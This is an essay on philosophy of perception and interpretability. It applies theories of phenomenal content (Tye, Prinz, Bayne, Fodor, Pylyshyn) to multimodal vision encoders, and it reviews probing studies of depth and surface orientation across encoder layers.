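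Bayne doubts that every case can be explained this way. Suppose someone sees an animal in the distance in poor light and suddenly realises that it is a dog. Bayne sees no reason why the colours and shapes in her experience must change at that moment. Prinz thinks the burden of proof lies with liberals. He asks them for a case in which recognition changes an experience without any sensory change, and says they have yet to find a clear one. Since everyone accepts that there are sensory qualities, he argues, the simplest theory includes only those.

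### A patient who could draw what he could not recognise

Associative agnosia looks like the case Prinz asks for. People with this disorder fail to recognise objects by sight, although in its pure form they still perceive shape normally. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called it "a normal percept stripped of its meaning". Bayne bases his argument on a patient Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described in 1971. For his first three weeks in hospital, the man didn't know what was on his plate until he tasted it. He described a stethoscope as "a long cord with a round thing at the end" and asked whether it was a watch. He failed to identify a comb, a key and a pipe, but recognised objects at once when he touched them.

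Yet he made excellent copies of line drawings that he could not name. He easily matched drawings of objects he didn't recognise, and he could tell apart complex abstract patterns that differed only slightly. But he could sort drawings by class only if he could first name what they showed.

Bayne argues that the man's visual experience had very plausibly changed. The man had lost no low-level content, since he could still do everything that requires only that content. He had lost the representation of objects as stethoscopes, combs and so on, so this representation must normally contribute to what seeing is like.

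Prinz replies that knowing what something is affects how people parse it. It can change which regions they see as figure and which as background, and it brings to mind emotions, images and the sound of the object's name. Prinz considers all of these sensory and thinks they explain what is missing in agnosia.

One detail of the case supports him. The patient sometimes failed to match patterns because he treated flaws in the paper or the printer's ink as part of the design. Most people would ignore a speck of ink once they saw that the drawing showed a key. The patient may therefore have divided images up differently from other people. His good copies don't rule this out, because a person can copy a drawing accurately line by line without seeing which lines belong together.

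But this defence works better for Tye's theory than for a strict reading of the 2.5-D sketch. Two people could assign the same depth and orientation to every visible patch of a pipe and still group the patches differently. If the patient's experience differed from a healthy person's only in grouping, phenomenal content includes more than Marr put in the sketch. Tye can accept that, because his list of observational features includes the shapes of whole figures.

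The case creates more trouble for Tye's account of recognition. In *Ten Problems*, he analyses seeing that something is a pipe as having a visual experience and forming a belief based on it. Bayne points out that the patient could have both and still not recognise the pipe in the normal way. When the examiner told him what an object was, such as a pipe, he usually nodded and said "Yes, I see it now", and he could often point out its parts. But if the examiner then suggested that it wasn't really a pipe, he was ready to give up the idea. He never wavered about objects he had touched or heard. Being told what an object was also seems to have helped only temporarily, although he presumably went on believing what the examiner had said.

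This is good evidence that visual recognition involves more than adding a belief to an experience of surfaces. It is weaker evidence that recognition contributes to what the experience is like, because the visual system might classify objects unconsciously. *Consciousness of Perception After Brain Damage* (2008) reviews evidence that some people with associative agnosia recognise objects implicitly: their behaviour reflects what an object is, although they can't consciously identify it. A conservative can point out that these patients have category information that doesn't make the object look familiar. A liberal can answer that they have lost the conscious part of recognition, which in healthy people belongs to the experience.

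Tye's reply therefore survives the agnosia case, but it relies on sensory differences that the tests on this patient didn't measure. If better tests showed that someone with agnosia grouped and located everything normally, Tye would have to say that objects look exactly the same to that person as to everyone else. Bayne thinks this is implausible.

Tye leaves tigers off the list of observational features because some other creature might look just like a tiger. Bayne also challenges this reasoning, arguing that nearly every feature has possible look-alikes. In some possible world, cracks might look just the way shadows look to us, but it doesn't follow that our experience never represents shadows. He suspects that Tye's argument depends on identifying phenomenal content with the properties an experience represents. Bayne prefers to include ways of representing properties, so that the same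 type of experience could represent one property in our world and a different one in another. If he is right, look-alikes can't show that a vision model's sensory outputs leave out kinds.

### Fodor's basic categories

Tye's conservatism also depends on what visual modules deliver, and Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to make modules a topic in psychology, seems to disagree with him about that. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor said that modules have "shallow" outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), this seems to mean that the outputs take little computation and are not very specific. Fodor thought that visual object recognition might still deliver concepts such as "dog" and "chair". Psychologists call these basic-level categories, which lie between broad categories such as "animal" and narrow ones such as "poodle". Shallowness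 excludes only highly theoretical concepts, such as "proton".

Fodor had some evidence that people categorise very quickly. In one experiment, participants watched a rapid series of pictures and tried to spot the one that fitted a description. They were right 70% of the time when each picture lasted 125 milliseconds, and 96% of the time at 167 milliseconds. That seems too fast for much deliberate reasoning, but we can't tell from speed alone whether the category comes from a visual module or from a fast process that follows it.

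If Fodor is right, Tye can't exclude dogs from phenomenal content simply by saying that experience contains the outputs of sensory modules. He could argue that the visual module stops earlier, as Marr's border between early and late vision suggests. Or he could accept that "dog" is an output but exclude it as a concept, since phenomenal content has to be nonconceptual.

The second answer assumes that vision can't represent dogs as a kind without using the concept of a dog. Ned Block disagrees in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, arguing that perception represents some categories without concepts. If Block is right and the visual module outputs a representation of such a category, the content of that representation could satisfy Tye's definition of phenomenal content. Tye would then have only his argument from look-alikes to exclude it. An image encoder raises the same problem, because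 its last layer may carry information that distinguishes dogs from other animals without containing anything that counts as a concept.

### Kemmerer's defence and the published response

Kemmerer, who studies language and the brain, defends the conservative view with evidence about concept cells, neurons in the anterior temporal lobes that respond to a particular person or place in very different pictures. One such cell might fire for photographs, portraits and line drawings of Bill Clinton. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks these cells encode what a person is conscious of, partly because they fire when people say they can see the picture. Kemmerer replies that damage to the anterior temporal lobes stops people from recognising famous faces but not from seeing them. He concludes that the cells help to identify a face but don't contribute to the experience of it.

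McClelland and Bayne, in *Concepts, contents, and consciousness*, a response in the same journal, argue that the same reasoning would wrongly exclude colour from visual experience. People who lose colour vision through brain damage still see objects, but nobody concludes that colour was never part of their experience. Similarly, recognition could normally be part of seeing a face even though people can see faces without it.

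This response also limits what Prinz can conclude from the injuries in the table. Damage to V4 and damage to the temporal lobe each impair part of vision and leave the rest in place. Prinz counts the first as a loss of experience and the second as a loss of recognition only, but the pattern of deficits doesn't require this. The best reason for treating them differently is that people who lose colour vision tend to say the world looks grey, while reports from people with agnosia make it much less clear whether objects look different to them.

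Kemmerer's other main argument is that experiences are specific and concepts are general. Following Prinz, he asks what it would be like to experience the general property of being a chair. People see a particular chair from a particular side, and an experience of a chair from no side seems impossible. McClelland and Bayne agree that experiences always include specific, viewer-centred content, but deny that they include only that. An experience could represent both a surface at a certain angle and the fact that it belongs to a chair.

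McClelland and Bayne also question whether experience is always so specific. They cite studies of "gist" perception, in which people quickly pick up whether a scene shows a forest or a beach, whether something is an animal or a vehicle, and the average mood of a crowd. They don't claim that these studies prove the liberal view, because people might register the gist of a scene unconsciously. But the results make it harder to assume that experience contains only fine detail.

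In a comment on Prinz's discussion, the philosopher Peter Carruthers says that he has given up the liberal view he defended in 2000. He now thinks that the brain attaches concepts to sensory information and broadcasts the two together to many systems, but that only the sensory part contributes to what the experience is like. McClelland and Bayne object that Carruthers has no explanation for why only that part should contribute. A similar question arises for Tye's later view, which requires conscious states to be in a global workspace, since category information can presumably enter a workspace too. Tye has to rely on his requirement that phenomenal content be nonconceptual to exclude category information from that content.

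Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues argue in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025) that a state is conscious only if its content has the right structure to be experienced and other systems have access to it. They cite experiments in which people don't have to report what they see. Activity in the prefrontal cortex drops substantially in these experiments, but in most of them some prefrontal areas remain linked to conscious vision. This counts against the idea that processing in sensory areas alone is enough for consciousness.

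Like Tye's and Prinz's theories, the proposal combines a type of content with a type of availability. It doesn't settle whether kinds are part of experience. Mudrik and colleagues suggest that perceptual organisation or the integration of information might give content the right structure, and a representation of a mug as a mug could conceivably have either.

### Three-dimensional shape

An object's full three-dimensional shape, which belongs to the last of Marr's three stages, is an intermediate case between its visible surfaces and its kind. Describing the mug's shape doesn't identify it as a mug, since an unfamiliar tool or a plaster replica could have the same shape.

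Peacocke and Bermúdez count representations of this type as nonconceptual. Their view has some intuitive appeal, because someone could apparently see the shape of a strange tool without having a concept of that shape. Raftopoulos and Müller think this intuition is misleading, and look instead at how the brain extracts the shape. They rely on the division between a visual stream for action, which uses viewer-centred descriptions of surfaces, and one for recognition, which describes shape in an object-centred way and draws on stored knowledge of specific objects. Because this knowledge affects how the recognition stream works out three-dimensional shape, they exclude such shape from nonconceptual content.

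The two sides use different tests, so they could agree about everything that happens in the brain and still disagree about three-dimensional shape. Peacocke and Bermúdez could accept that knowledge often helps people see the back of a mug as round, and still say that they don't need the concept of a cylinder to do so.

Even if Peacocke and Bermúdez are right that object-centred shape is nonconceptual, it might not contribute to what seeing is like. Prinz would exclude it because people always see things from a particular position. But McClelland and Bayne's reply about chairs applies to shapes too. A round plate lying on a table looks tilted away from the viewer, and it also looks round. An experience could include both the tilt, which depends on where the viewer is, and the roundness, which doesn't. Tye's list of observational features also supports including object-centred shape, since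 a square tile remains square from every angle.

Raftopoulos and Müller's reason for excluding three-dimensional shape may not apply to a vision encoder. An ordinary encoder has no feedback from later layers, and researchers could train one to recover whole shapes from many views of unfamiliar objects without teaching it what the objects are. If its shape representations didn't depend on knowledge of particular kinds of object, they could pass Raftopoulos and Müller's test even though the corresponding human representations fail it.

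### What an investigator should seek

A researcher who follows Jackendoff and Prinz should look for states that represent the distance, orientation and colour of each patch of the mug visible from the camera's position. These states should change if the mug turns so that its handle comes into view, but not if someone swaps the mug for a plaster replica with the same surface. Prinz would also require the information to be available to something like working memory.

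Peacocke and Bermúdez's view also gives a reason to look for object-centred shape. A state with this content would stay the same when the mug turned, but would differ between the mug and a bowl. It would also represent the curve of the mug's far side, which the photograph doesn't show.

On the liberal view, the researcher should also look for category information. If Fodor is right about which categories vision delivers, she should expect "mug" or "cup" before "kitchenware" or the name of a manufacturer. She should be wary of a single vector that labels the whole photograph, because McClelland and Bayne think that people probably experience something as a chair only while also experiencing how it looks from where they are. The closest match in a model would be category information in the image tokens that cover the mug, along with information about the depth and orientation of its surface.

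All of these views include visible surfaces in phenomenal content, so it makes sense to look for surface information first. If a layer carries both surface and category information, conservatives and liberals could both choose it and disagree about which part of its content is phenomenal. A conservative can accept the layer as a sensory output and say, as Carruthers does about human vision, that only the surface information would contribute to what an experience is like.

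## Where the sensory stage ends in a model with a separate vision encoder

In a model like LLaVA-1.5, the obvious candidate for Tye's sensory output is the output of the vision encoder. The encoder looks much like a module in Jerry Fodor's sense.

Four of Fodor's nine marks of modules matter most here. A module accepts only a restricted domain of inputs, operates whether or not its owner wants it to, is encapsulated, and has shallow outputs.

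A vision encoder has the first three of these marks more clearly than human vision does. It accepts only arrays of pixels, whereas the human visual cortex also contributes to touch. In an experiment Block describes in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, researchers used a magnetic pulse to disrupt the occipital lobe, the part of the cortex most specialised for vision, while blindfolded people felt a ridged surface. The people could still feel the texture but couldn't tell which way the ridges ran. An encoder's operation is also mandatory, since with fixed weights it always computes the same vectors from the same photograph. People have more choice in at least one case Block mentions, because they can hear sine-wave speech, an artificial imitation of speech, as either words or noise. Finally, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 is encapsulated, because it finishes running before the language model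 starts.

It's much less clear that the encoder's output is shallow. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a version of CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The network's output evidently reflected what a written word refers to, which goes beyond even the basic categories Fodor allowed.

The three marks that the encoder clearly has don't help to choose a layer. The first 12 layers of the encoder are just as restricted, mandatory and closed as all 24. In some models, even image tokens inside the language model are closed to the user's question, because they come before it in the sequence. So only the shallowness of the output can determine where the sensory stage ends, and Fodor left this mark vague. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, asks why Fodor's visual module shouldn't also deliver the information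 that one's king is in check.

### How closed human vision is

In *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1999) gives a more definite account of where human vision stops. He accepts that knowledge affects what people take themselves to see, but argues that it can do so only before early vision, when a person directs her attention, and after it, when she identifies what is there. He calls early vision itself cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs and goals can't change what it computes in a way that makes sense given their content.

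Illusions are the most familiar evidence that knowing something doesn't always change what people see. An Ames room has a distorted shape that looks normal from one spot. From there, a person on one side looks much bigger than a person on the other, even to someone who built the room. Everybody knows that solid objects can't pass through each other, but people still see it happen when a rod is fixed through a rotating trapezoidal window. The window seems to swing back and forth while the rod seems to go all the way round, so the rod appears to pass through the frame.

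Early vision can still look intelligent, which Pylyshyn explains by assumptions built into it. One is that moving points usually belong to rigid objects. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four points that don't lie in one plane determine their three-dimensional arrangement if the distances between them stay fixed. A system that works as if objects were rigid will therefore usually recover the right shape without knowing what the object is. It will also recover a shape from dots moving on a flat screen, where people see depth even though they know the screen is flat.

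Pylyshyn also cites experiments with random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns that produce an impression of depth when the two eyes' images fuse. Telling people what they should see or showing them a solid model of the object made no significant difference to how easily they fused the patterns. Having seen the same stereogram before did help, and the benefit lasted at least three weeks.

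Pylyshyn thinks the output of early vision includes a layout of surfaces in depth, roughly Marr's 2.5-D sketch. Early vision sorts things by shape well enough for them to be looked up in memory, but it doesn't identify them. This supports Tye's view of what the visual module outputs but not Tye's view of experience, because Pylyshyn says we experience the world as we know it and "not the output of the visual system itself". Pylyshyn also thinks the visual system's representation of a scene is more like a description than a picture, while Tye calls sensory outputs maplike. Müller likewise places conscious visual experience after the encapsulated stage and says that it involves concepts.

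In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl argue that none of the many experiments that seem to contradict Pylyshyn provides compelling evidence. They count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report effects of beliefs, desires, emotions and similar states on what people see. Some report that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, or that a room looks darker to people who have been thinking about their own unethical actions. Firestone and Scholl trace the reported effects to a few recurring flaws in method.

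One of their tests is named after El Greco. An eye defect that stretched everything he saw can't explain his elongated figures, as critics once supposed, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to the study of unethical actions, in which people had rated the brightness of the room by choosing a number. They repeated it with patches of grey in place of the numbers. If thinking about misdeeds made everything look darker, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have disappeared. People still chose darker patches, so the effect can't have been a change in how the room looked.

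This is a good argument against particular experiments, but it works only where the supposed distortion would affect the measuring scale as much as the thing measured. Firestone and Scholl also set aside cases in which a person changes the input to vision, for example by closing her eyes, and they treat many effects of attention the same way. Block thinks the comparison is strained because attention strengthens some signals and suppresses others across much of the visual field.

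Block accepts many of their criticisms but thinks that knowledge often affects perception when an image is ambiguous. In one experiment he describes, people had to say whether an arrangement of incomplete discs suggested a shape with bulging or pinched sides. Those told to treat the discs as belonging together did much better than those told not to. The instruction helped only when a smooth curve could join the edges of the discs, so knowledge had an effect only where the image allowed it. Block also points out that when the Necker cube (a line drawing of a transparent cube) reverses, different faces appear in front. If knowledge can influence such reversals, it affects the representation of surfaces, which Pylyshyn thought it could not affect.

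Block draws the border between perception and cognition by format rather than encapsulation. He holds that perception is by its nature iconic (roughly, picture-like), nonconceptual and nonpropositional, and that cognition isn't. *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) objects that much of cognition also depends on iconic representations. The objection matters for multimodal models because image tokens usually keep their link to parts of the picture after they enter the language model. If thought can use picture-like representations, finding them in the language model doesn't show that the sensory stage continues there.

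Block also relies on experimental signatures of perception. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, a review of his book, reports that he considers adaptation the most important. For example, someone who stares at a blue surface for a minute will see the next thing they look at as yellower. Adaptation can't be used as a test on a typical vision encoder, because its weights are fixed and it processes each photograph afresh.

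If Block is right, an ordinary encoder is more encapsulated than human vision. If a user uploads a drawing of a Necker cube and says it shows a cube from below, only the language model can use the remark to settle which face is in front. The language model can still influence the encoder indirectly. Since 2025, some models, including OpenAI's o3, have been able to crop and enlarge parts of a picture while they reason. Where such a model has a separate encoder, sending it an enlarged crop changes the encoder's input but not its processing. Pylyshyn would compare this with shifting attention.

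### Müller's argument from learning to see

The evidence so far concerns adults, but Müller argues that vision must at least begin with an encapsulated stage. He asks how an infant who opens her eyes can learn anything from the signals she receives. He borrows John Searle's example of a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any of them. Connecting the room to a camera wouldn't help the man, because the camera's signals would be "just more Chinese" to him. An infant's mind would be in the same position if it received only uninterpreted signals.

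Müller concludes that something must already organise the signals in space, so that edges and areas appear as edges and areas and the infant can tell objects apart. This stage can't depend on concepts she has learned, because she needs it to learn them. It must therefore be innate, and encapsulated at least at the start. He expects its output to be somewhere near the 2.5-D sketch.

Müller compares the visual module to the built-in program that starts a computer and loads its operating system. Once the computer is running, a user can change that program's settings, and he accepts that concepts might likewise come to influence the module. His argument is therefore compatible with the influence of knowledge that Block finds in adults.

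CLIP is an awkward case for Müller. Before training, its weights were random, and so were the vectors that encode each patch's position. Apart from the division into patches, the design gave it almost no information about space, not even which patches were neighbours. Training on about 400 million captioned images still taught it to classify photographs. This suggests that a visual system can start learning without an innate stage that produces anything like a 2.5-D sketch.

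Müller could reply that the patches and the training procedure count as innate structure, but they amount to far less than he thinks vision needs. He could also say that CLIP's vectors mean nothing to CLIP, so it hasn't solved the infant's problem. That may be true, but then his argument is about what it takes to understand a representation, and no longer shows that learning to see requires an encapsulated stage. The argument might still hold for infants, who learn from far fewer examples and without captions.

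### Influence at run time and influence in training

CLIP's training also complicates the claim that its image encoder is encapsulated. A second network turned each caption into a vector, and training adjusted both networks so that a photograph's vector was close to the vector for its own caption and far from the vectors for other captions. Language may therefore have shaped everything the image encoder represents, even though no words reach it when it runs, except as pixels in a picture.

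Defenders of encapsulation can answer this, because they allow experience to change human vision too. Block notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn denied only that cognition affects perception while it is happening. Pylyshyn describes people who practised telling textures apart and improved only with the trained eye and in the trained part of the visual field, so the change was probably local to early visual cortex. Firestone and Scholl point out that people tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as a figure in front of a background. The tendency disappears when the outline is upside down, even if people know what it shows. Their knowledge therefore can't explain the tendency, so experience must have made their vision more sensitive to certain contours.

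Pylyshyn goes further and suggests that a judgement repeated often enough may become automatic and lose its access to long-term memory, at which point he counts it as part of the visual system. He thinks vision could even come to recognise printed words this way. By the same rule, every layer of CLIP's encoder belongs to vision, however much training on captions shaped it.

Training the vision encoder on captions doesn't count against its encapsulation. Encapsulation depends on whether telling the system something now changes what the encoder computes, and a text prompt doesn't change the vectors LLaVA-1.5's encoder produces.

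However, the comparison with human perceptual learning is weaker for what the encoder represents. Practice with textures makes people better at distinguishing features that their vision already represents, whereas training on captions helped to determine which features CLIP would represent at all. The best-known evidence that language alters human vision is also weaker than it looks. People distinguish two colours faster if their language has different words for them, but the advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time. Block argues that if language had altered the visual system, the verbal task wouldn't remove the effect.

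So an encoder can be fully encapsulated and still carry category information that it acquired from language.

### Choosing which layer to read

Engineers also partly decide which of an encoder's states count as its output. CLIP's encoder has an extra token that gathers information about the whole photograph and doesn't stand for any patch. In training, CLIP compares the caption only with this summary token as it leaves the last layer, so the image tokens leaving that layer don't affect the comparison.

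LLaVA-1.5 discards the summary token and takes the 576 image tokens after layer 23, so the language model receives nothing from layer 24. The encoder's output therefore depends on whether it is used for CLIP's caption matching or for LLaVA-1.5, even though its weights are the same. Only the output used by LLaVA-1.5 has parts that correspond to parts of the scene, as Tye's maplike format requires.

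Other open models make different choices:

| Model | Encoder layers the connector reads | What happens to the encoder when developers train the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | Layer 23 of 24 | Stays frozen |
| Molmo (2024) | Layers 15 and 22 of 24, joined together | Changes |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | The last layer | Changes |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | The last layer | Stays frozen, and serves language models of three sizes |

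Qwen3-VL, also from 2025, sends information from several encoder layers to different layers of the language model. Meta's researchers found that features from the middle layers of their Perception Encoder (2025) were better than its output for many tasks. They then trained the network further so that those features appeared at the end.

Tye defines sensory outputs by what they supply, so his boundary can depend on the wiring without being arbitrary. It also means that nobody can identify an encoder's sensory output without saying which system it supplies. Evolution and development did the wiring in human beings, and engineers do it in a model. In LLaVA-1.5, a description of surfaces in a middle layer would matter to Tye only if it survived to layer 23.

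When developers retrain the encoder together with the language model, training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce errors in the language model's answers. The prompt still doesn't affect the encoder at run time, but the encoder's representations now depend partly on what helped that language model answer during training. Results for the original encoder may therefore not hold for the retrained copy.

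### Which side the connector is on

The connector could count as the last step of the sensory module or as the beginning of cognition. LLaVA-1.5's design gives a strong case for placing it in the sensory module. The connector never receives the prompt, and it converts each image token separately, so it can't combine information from different parts of the picture. Its outputs are also the first states that the language model can use directly, as Tye requires of sensory outputs.

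Connectors in other models do more. The one in Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one, which produces a coarser map. The one in Idefics2, an open model from 2024, uses attention to condense all the tokens into 64, none of which has to represent a particular region. In InstructBLIP, from 2023, the connector also receives the user's instruction, so it can extract the visual features relevant to it. That connector isn't encapsulated, so by Pylyshyn's standard it lies outside early vision. Whether a connector falls inside the boundary therefore depends on the model.

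Even where the connector belongs to the module, it might discard some of what the encoder represents. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, looked for such losses in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They first compared each picture's nearest neighbours, meaning the pictures in a collection whose vectors were most similar to its own, before and after the connector. If *N* is the set of a picture's *k* nearest neighbours before the connector and *N′* the set afterwards, the overlap is

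|*N* ∩ *N′*| / *k*.

If two of a picture's three nearest neighbours stay the same, for example, the overlap is 0.67.

Li and colleagues used three collections of pictures and set *k* to 10, 50 and 100. The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, and was highest, at 61.6%, for LLaVA with 100 neighbours. In their summary, they report that 40–60% of neighbours changed, but this describes only these two models. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% changed.

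They also tested how well the vectors could find pictures of the same species in a collection covering 200 species of bird. The scores give the percentage of searches in which the five nearest pictures included the right species:

| Model | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

The paper's text gives LLaVA's fall as 41.4%, but the fall calculated from these scores is about 21%. Qwen2.5-VL lost the most neighbours but improved greatly. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its developers retrained the encoder and its connector merges neighbouring patches.

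A connector can change which pictures are nearest neighbours without losing information. Suppose two numbers describe each picture, and pictures A, B and C have the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of A is B. If a connector multiplies the first number by three, B moves to (3, 0) and the nearest neighbour of A becomes C, but dividing the first number by three would recover the original values. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may reflect this kind of rearrangement.

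Their other experiment tests for information loss more directly. For each model, they trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output, and measured the error for each patch. On a standard set of photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers had normalised the vectors, so if these figures are averages over all the numbers in a vector, an error of about 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. LLaVA's connector seems to rearrange the encoder's information and lose little of it. The high errors for the other two are harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues say, the reconstructing network may have failed to learn.

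The information LLaVA loses may sometimes affect its output. When asked for the fifth number in one photograph, it answered "18" instead of 8, and the patches showing that number had some of the highest errors in the picture. Across many questions, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches relevant to the answer had higher errors. But one of the clearest measurements of this link was a correlation of only −0.08 between a picture's error and the quality of LLaVA's caption for it.

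None of these tests measured depth or surface orientation separately. Two pictures can be neighbours because they show the same kind of bird or because they show surfaces at similar angles, and the overlap measure doesn't distinguish these cases. For LLaVA, the low reconstruction error makes it likely that most of any surface information present at layer 23 reaches the language model, so it matters little whether researchers look for it just before or just after the connector. In Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL the choice could matter a lot, and researchers would have to test both places.

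## Testing layers for depth and surface orientation

In most of the vision encoders that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026, depth is easiest to recover from a layer in the last third of the network. For a close relative of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the best layer is the 19th of 24, and the last layer is only a little worse. Some description of visible surfaces therefore probably survives to layer 23, where LLaVA-1.5's connector takes its input. The evidence comes from probes, small models trained to read a chosen property from a network's internal activity. A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network, so its score means little without controls.

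### How to probe a layer

The researcher starts with photographs for which she knows the depth and surface normal at every point. Most studies use NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with Microsoft's Kinect, a camera that also measures distance. She sets some photographs aside for testing, runs all of them through the encoder, and saves the vector for every image token at every layer. She keeps the encoder frozen, meaning its weights don't change, because otherwise a good score might show only that the network can learn to represent surfaces.

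She then trains a separate probe for each layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies every token's vector by the same learned matrix and adds the same learned constants. The vectors in CLIP's large encoder have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for surface normals learns 3 × 1,024 + 3 = 3,075 numbers, compared with about 300 million in the encoder. She scores each probe on the photographs she set aside, then compares the scores with controls, such as the scores of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

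For surface normals, the usual score is the angle between the predicted direction and the true one. A normal is an arrow of length 1, and three numbers describe it: how far it points to the right, upwards and towards the camera. If the true normal is *n* and the predicted normal is *m*, the error is

θ = arccos(*n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂ + *n*₃*m*₃).

Suppose a flat panel faces the camera, so its normal is (0, 0, 1). Turning it 30 degrees about a vertical axis changes the normal to (sin 30°, 0, cos 30°), or about (0.5, 0, 0.87). A probe that still outputs (0, 0, 1) has an angular error of arccos 0.87, or about 30 degrees.

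When the panel turns relative to the camera, a viewer-centred code must change, but an object-centred code can stay the same because the panel's front still points straight out from the panel. If a probe gives the right normals for panels at many angles, the layer must contain information about how they lie relative to the viewer, though not necessarily as a surface map. A complicated probe could combine an object-centred description with a separate record of the object's rotation and calculate the viewer-centred normal itself. A linear probe can't do this in general, so its success is better evidence of something like the 2.5-D sketch.

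Researchers summarise errors in several ways, which can give different impressions of the same probe. If a probe is off by 5 degrees on three patches and by 45 degrees on a fourth, its average error is 15 degrees. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, is about 23 degrees. The probe is still within 11.25 degrees, a common threshold, on 75% of the patches. For depth, a prediction commonly counts as correct if it differs from the true distance by a factor of less than 1.25. If the panel is 2 metres away, any prediction between 1.6 and 2.5 metres is correct.

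### Which layers carry depth and orientation

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, looked for the best layer for depth in nine encoders, including two of their own. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a depth decoder on one layer at a time:

| Encoder | What it learned from | Best layer for depth | Error at best layer | Error at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | Captions | 19 of 24 | 0.366 | 0.397 |
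| AIMv2, 3B | Captions and images | 16 of 24 | 0.311 | 0.326 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 21 of 27 | 0.339 | 0.369 |
| SigLIP 2, medium | Captions and images | 25 of 27 | 0.306 | 0.329 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | Captions and images | 34 of 40 | 0.302 | 0.324 |
| DINOv2, large | Images alone | 23 of 24 | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| DINOv2, giant | Images alone | 27 of 40 | 0.279 | 0.290 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 39 of 50 | 0.249 | 0.309 |
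| Perception Encoder, retrained for spatial tasks | Captions, then its own features and object outlines | 46 of 50 | 0.262 | 0.275 |

The last layer is never the best, but in most of these encoders it isn't much worse. The CLIP encoder in the table has the same design as LLaVA-1.5's encoder, except that it takes smaller images. Its error rises by only 8% from layer 19 to layer 24, so the error at layer 23 is unlikely to be much higher than at the best layer.

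The loss is larger in the original Perception Encoder, whose error rises by 24%. Bolya and colleagues identified one change in its later layers. Up to layer 32, each token attends mainly to nearby parts of the picture. From layer 33, every token also attends to a few tokens in the background, which seem to collect information about the whole scene. Following a point from one video frame to the next works best with layer 32, just before this change, but depth is easiest to recover seven layers later. So no single layer is best for all spatial information, even within one encoder.

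The table also leaves out surface orientation. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained identical linear probes for orientation and depth on the large version of DINOv2. Orientation was easiest to read at layer 18 of 24 and depth at layer 21, while a test of category information peaked at layer 24. Orientation also peaked earliest in MAE and iBOT, two other encoders that learned from images alone. Marr's 2.5-D sketch contains depth and orientation together, but no single layer of DINOv2 is best for both.

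Bolya and colleagues found that a different layer of the same network, layer 23, was best for depth. Their decoder could combine information from different parts of the picture, whereas a linear probe reads each token separately. The best layer therefore depends on the probe as well as the network.

Results for DINOv2's successor vary too. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that depth prediction peaks around layer 32 of 40 in the largest version, where it is only slightly better than at the last layer. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that depth became steadily easier to predict through all 24 layers of DINOv3-Large. That analysis used 100 photographs, a small sample for finding a peak.

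A layer with viewer-centred information may also contain object-centred information. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) tested whether probes could recover the angles of finger joints from photographs of hands. These angles are object-centred because they stay the same from every viewpoint. In several vision encoders, the probes accounted for 11–28% of the variation in the angles at layer 4, and for a peak of about 55% between layers 16 and 20. The peak is close to the layers where Zhou and colleagues found surface normals and depth in DINOv2.

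In Tye's theory, sensory outputs have to supply the cognitive system, so the relevant result is how much surface information remains where the connector takes its input from the encoder, not which layer scores highest.

### The 2024 comparison

In an influential earlier comparison, *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested 26 trained networks, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and MiDaS, which was trained to estimate depth. They used images of rooms from NYU Depth V2 and images of single objects from NAVI, which shows 36 objects in many poses and settings. They scored predicted surface normals by root-mean-square angular error and by the share that fell within 11.25, 22.5 and 30 degrees of the correct direction.

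DINOv2 did best on depth and surface normals, and Stable Diffusion was close behind. Probes on both models recovered details as small as chair legs. MiDaS did worse than both, although it was the only one of the three trained on known depths. CLIP did badly, and its predicted depth maps were blurry. El Banani and colleagues suspected that learning from captions was the main cause, but couldn't explain why.

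Later results count against that suspicion. The Perception Encoder also learned by matching pictures with captions, and Bolya and colleagues recovered depth more accurately from its best layer than from any layer of DINOv2. They credit changes in training, such as starting with small pictures and moving to larger ones. DINOv2 may also have had an advantage in the 2024 tests, because its makers selected its training photographs using several existing collections, including NYU Depth V2.

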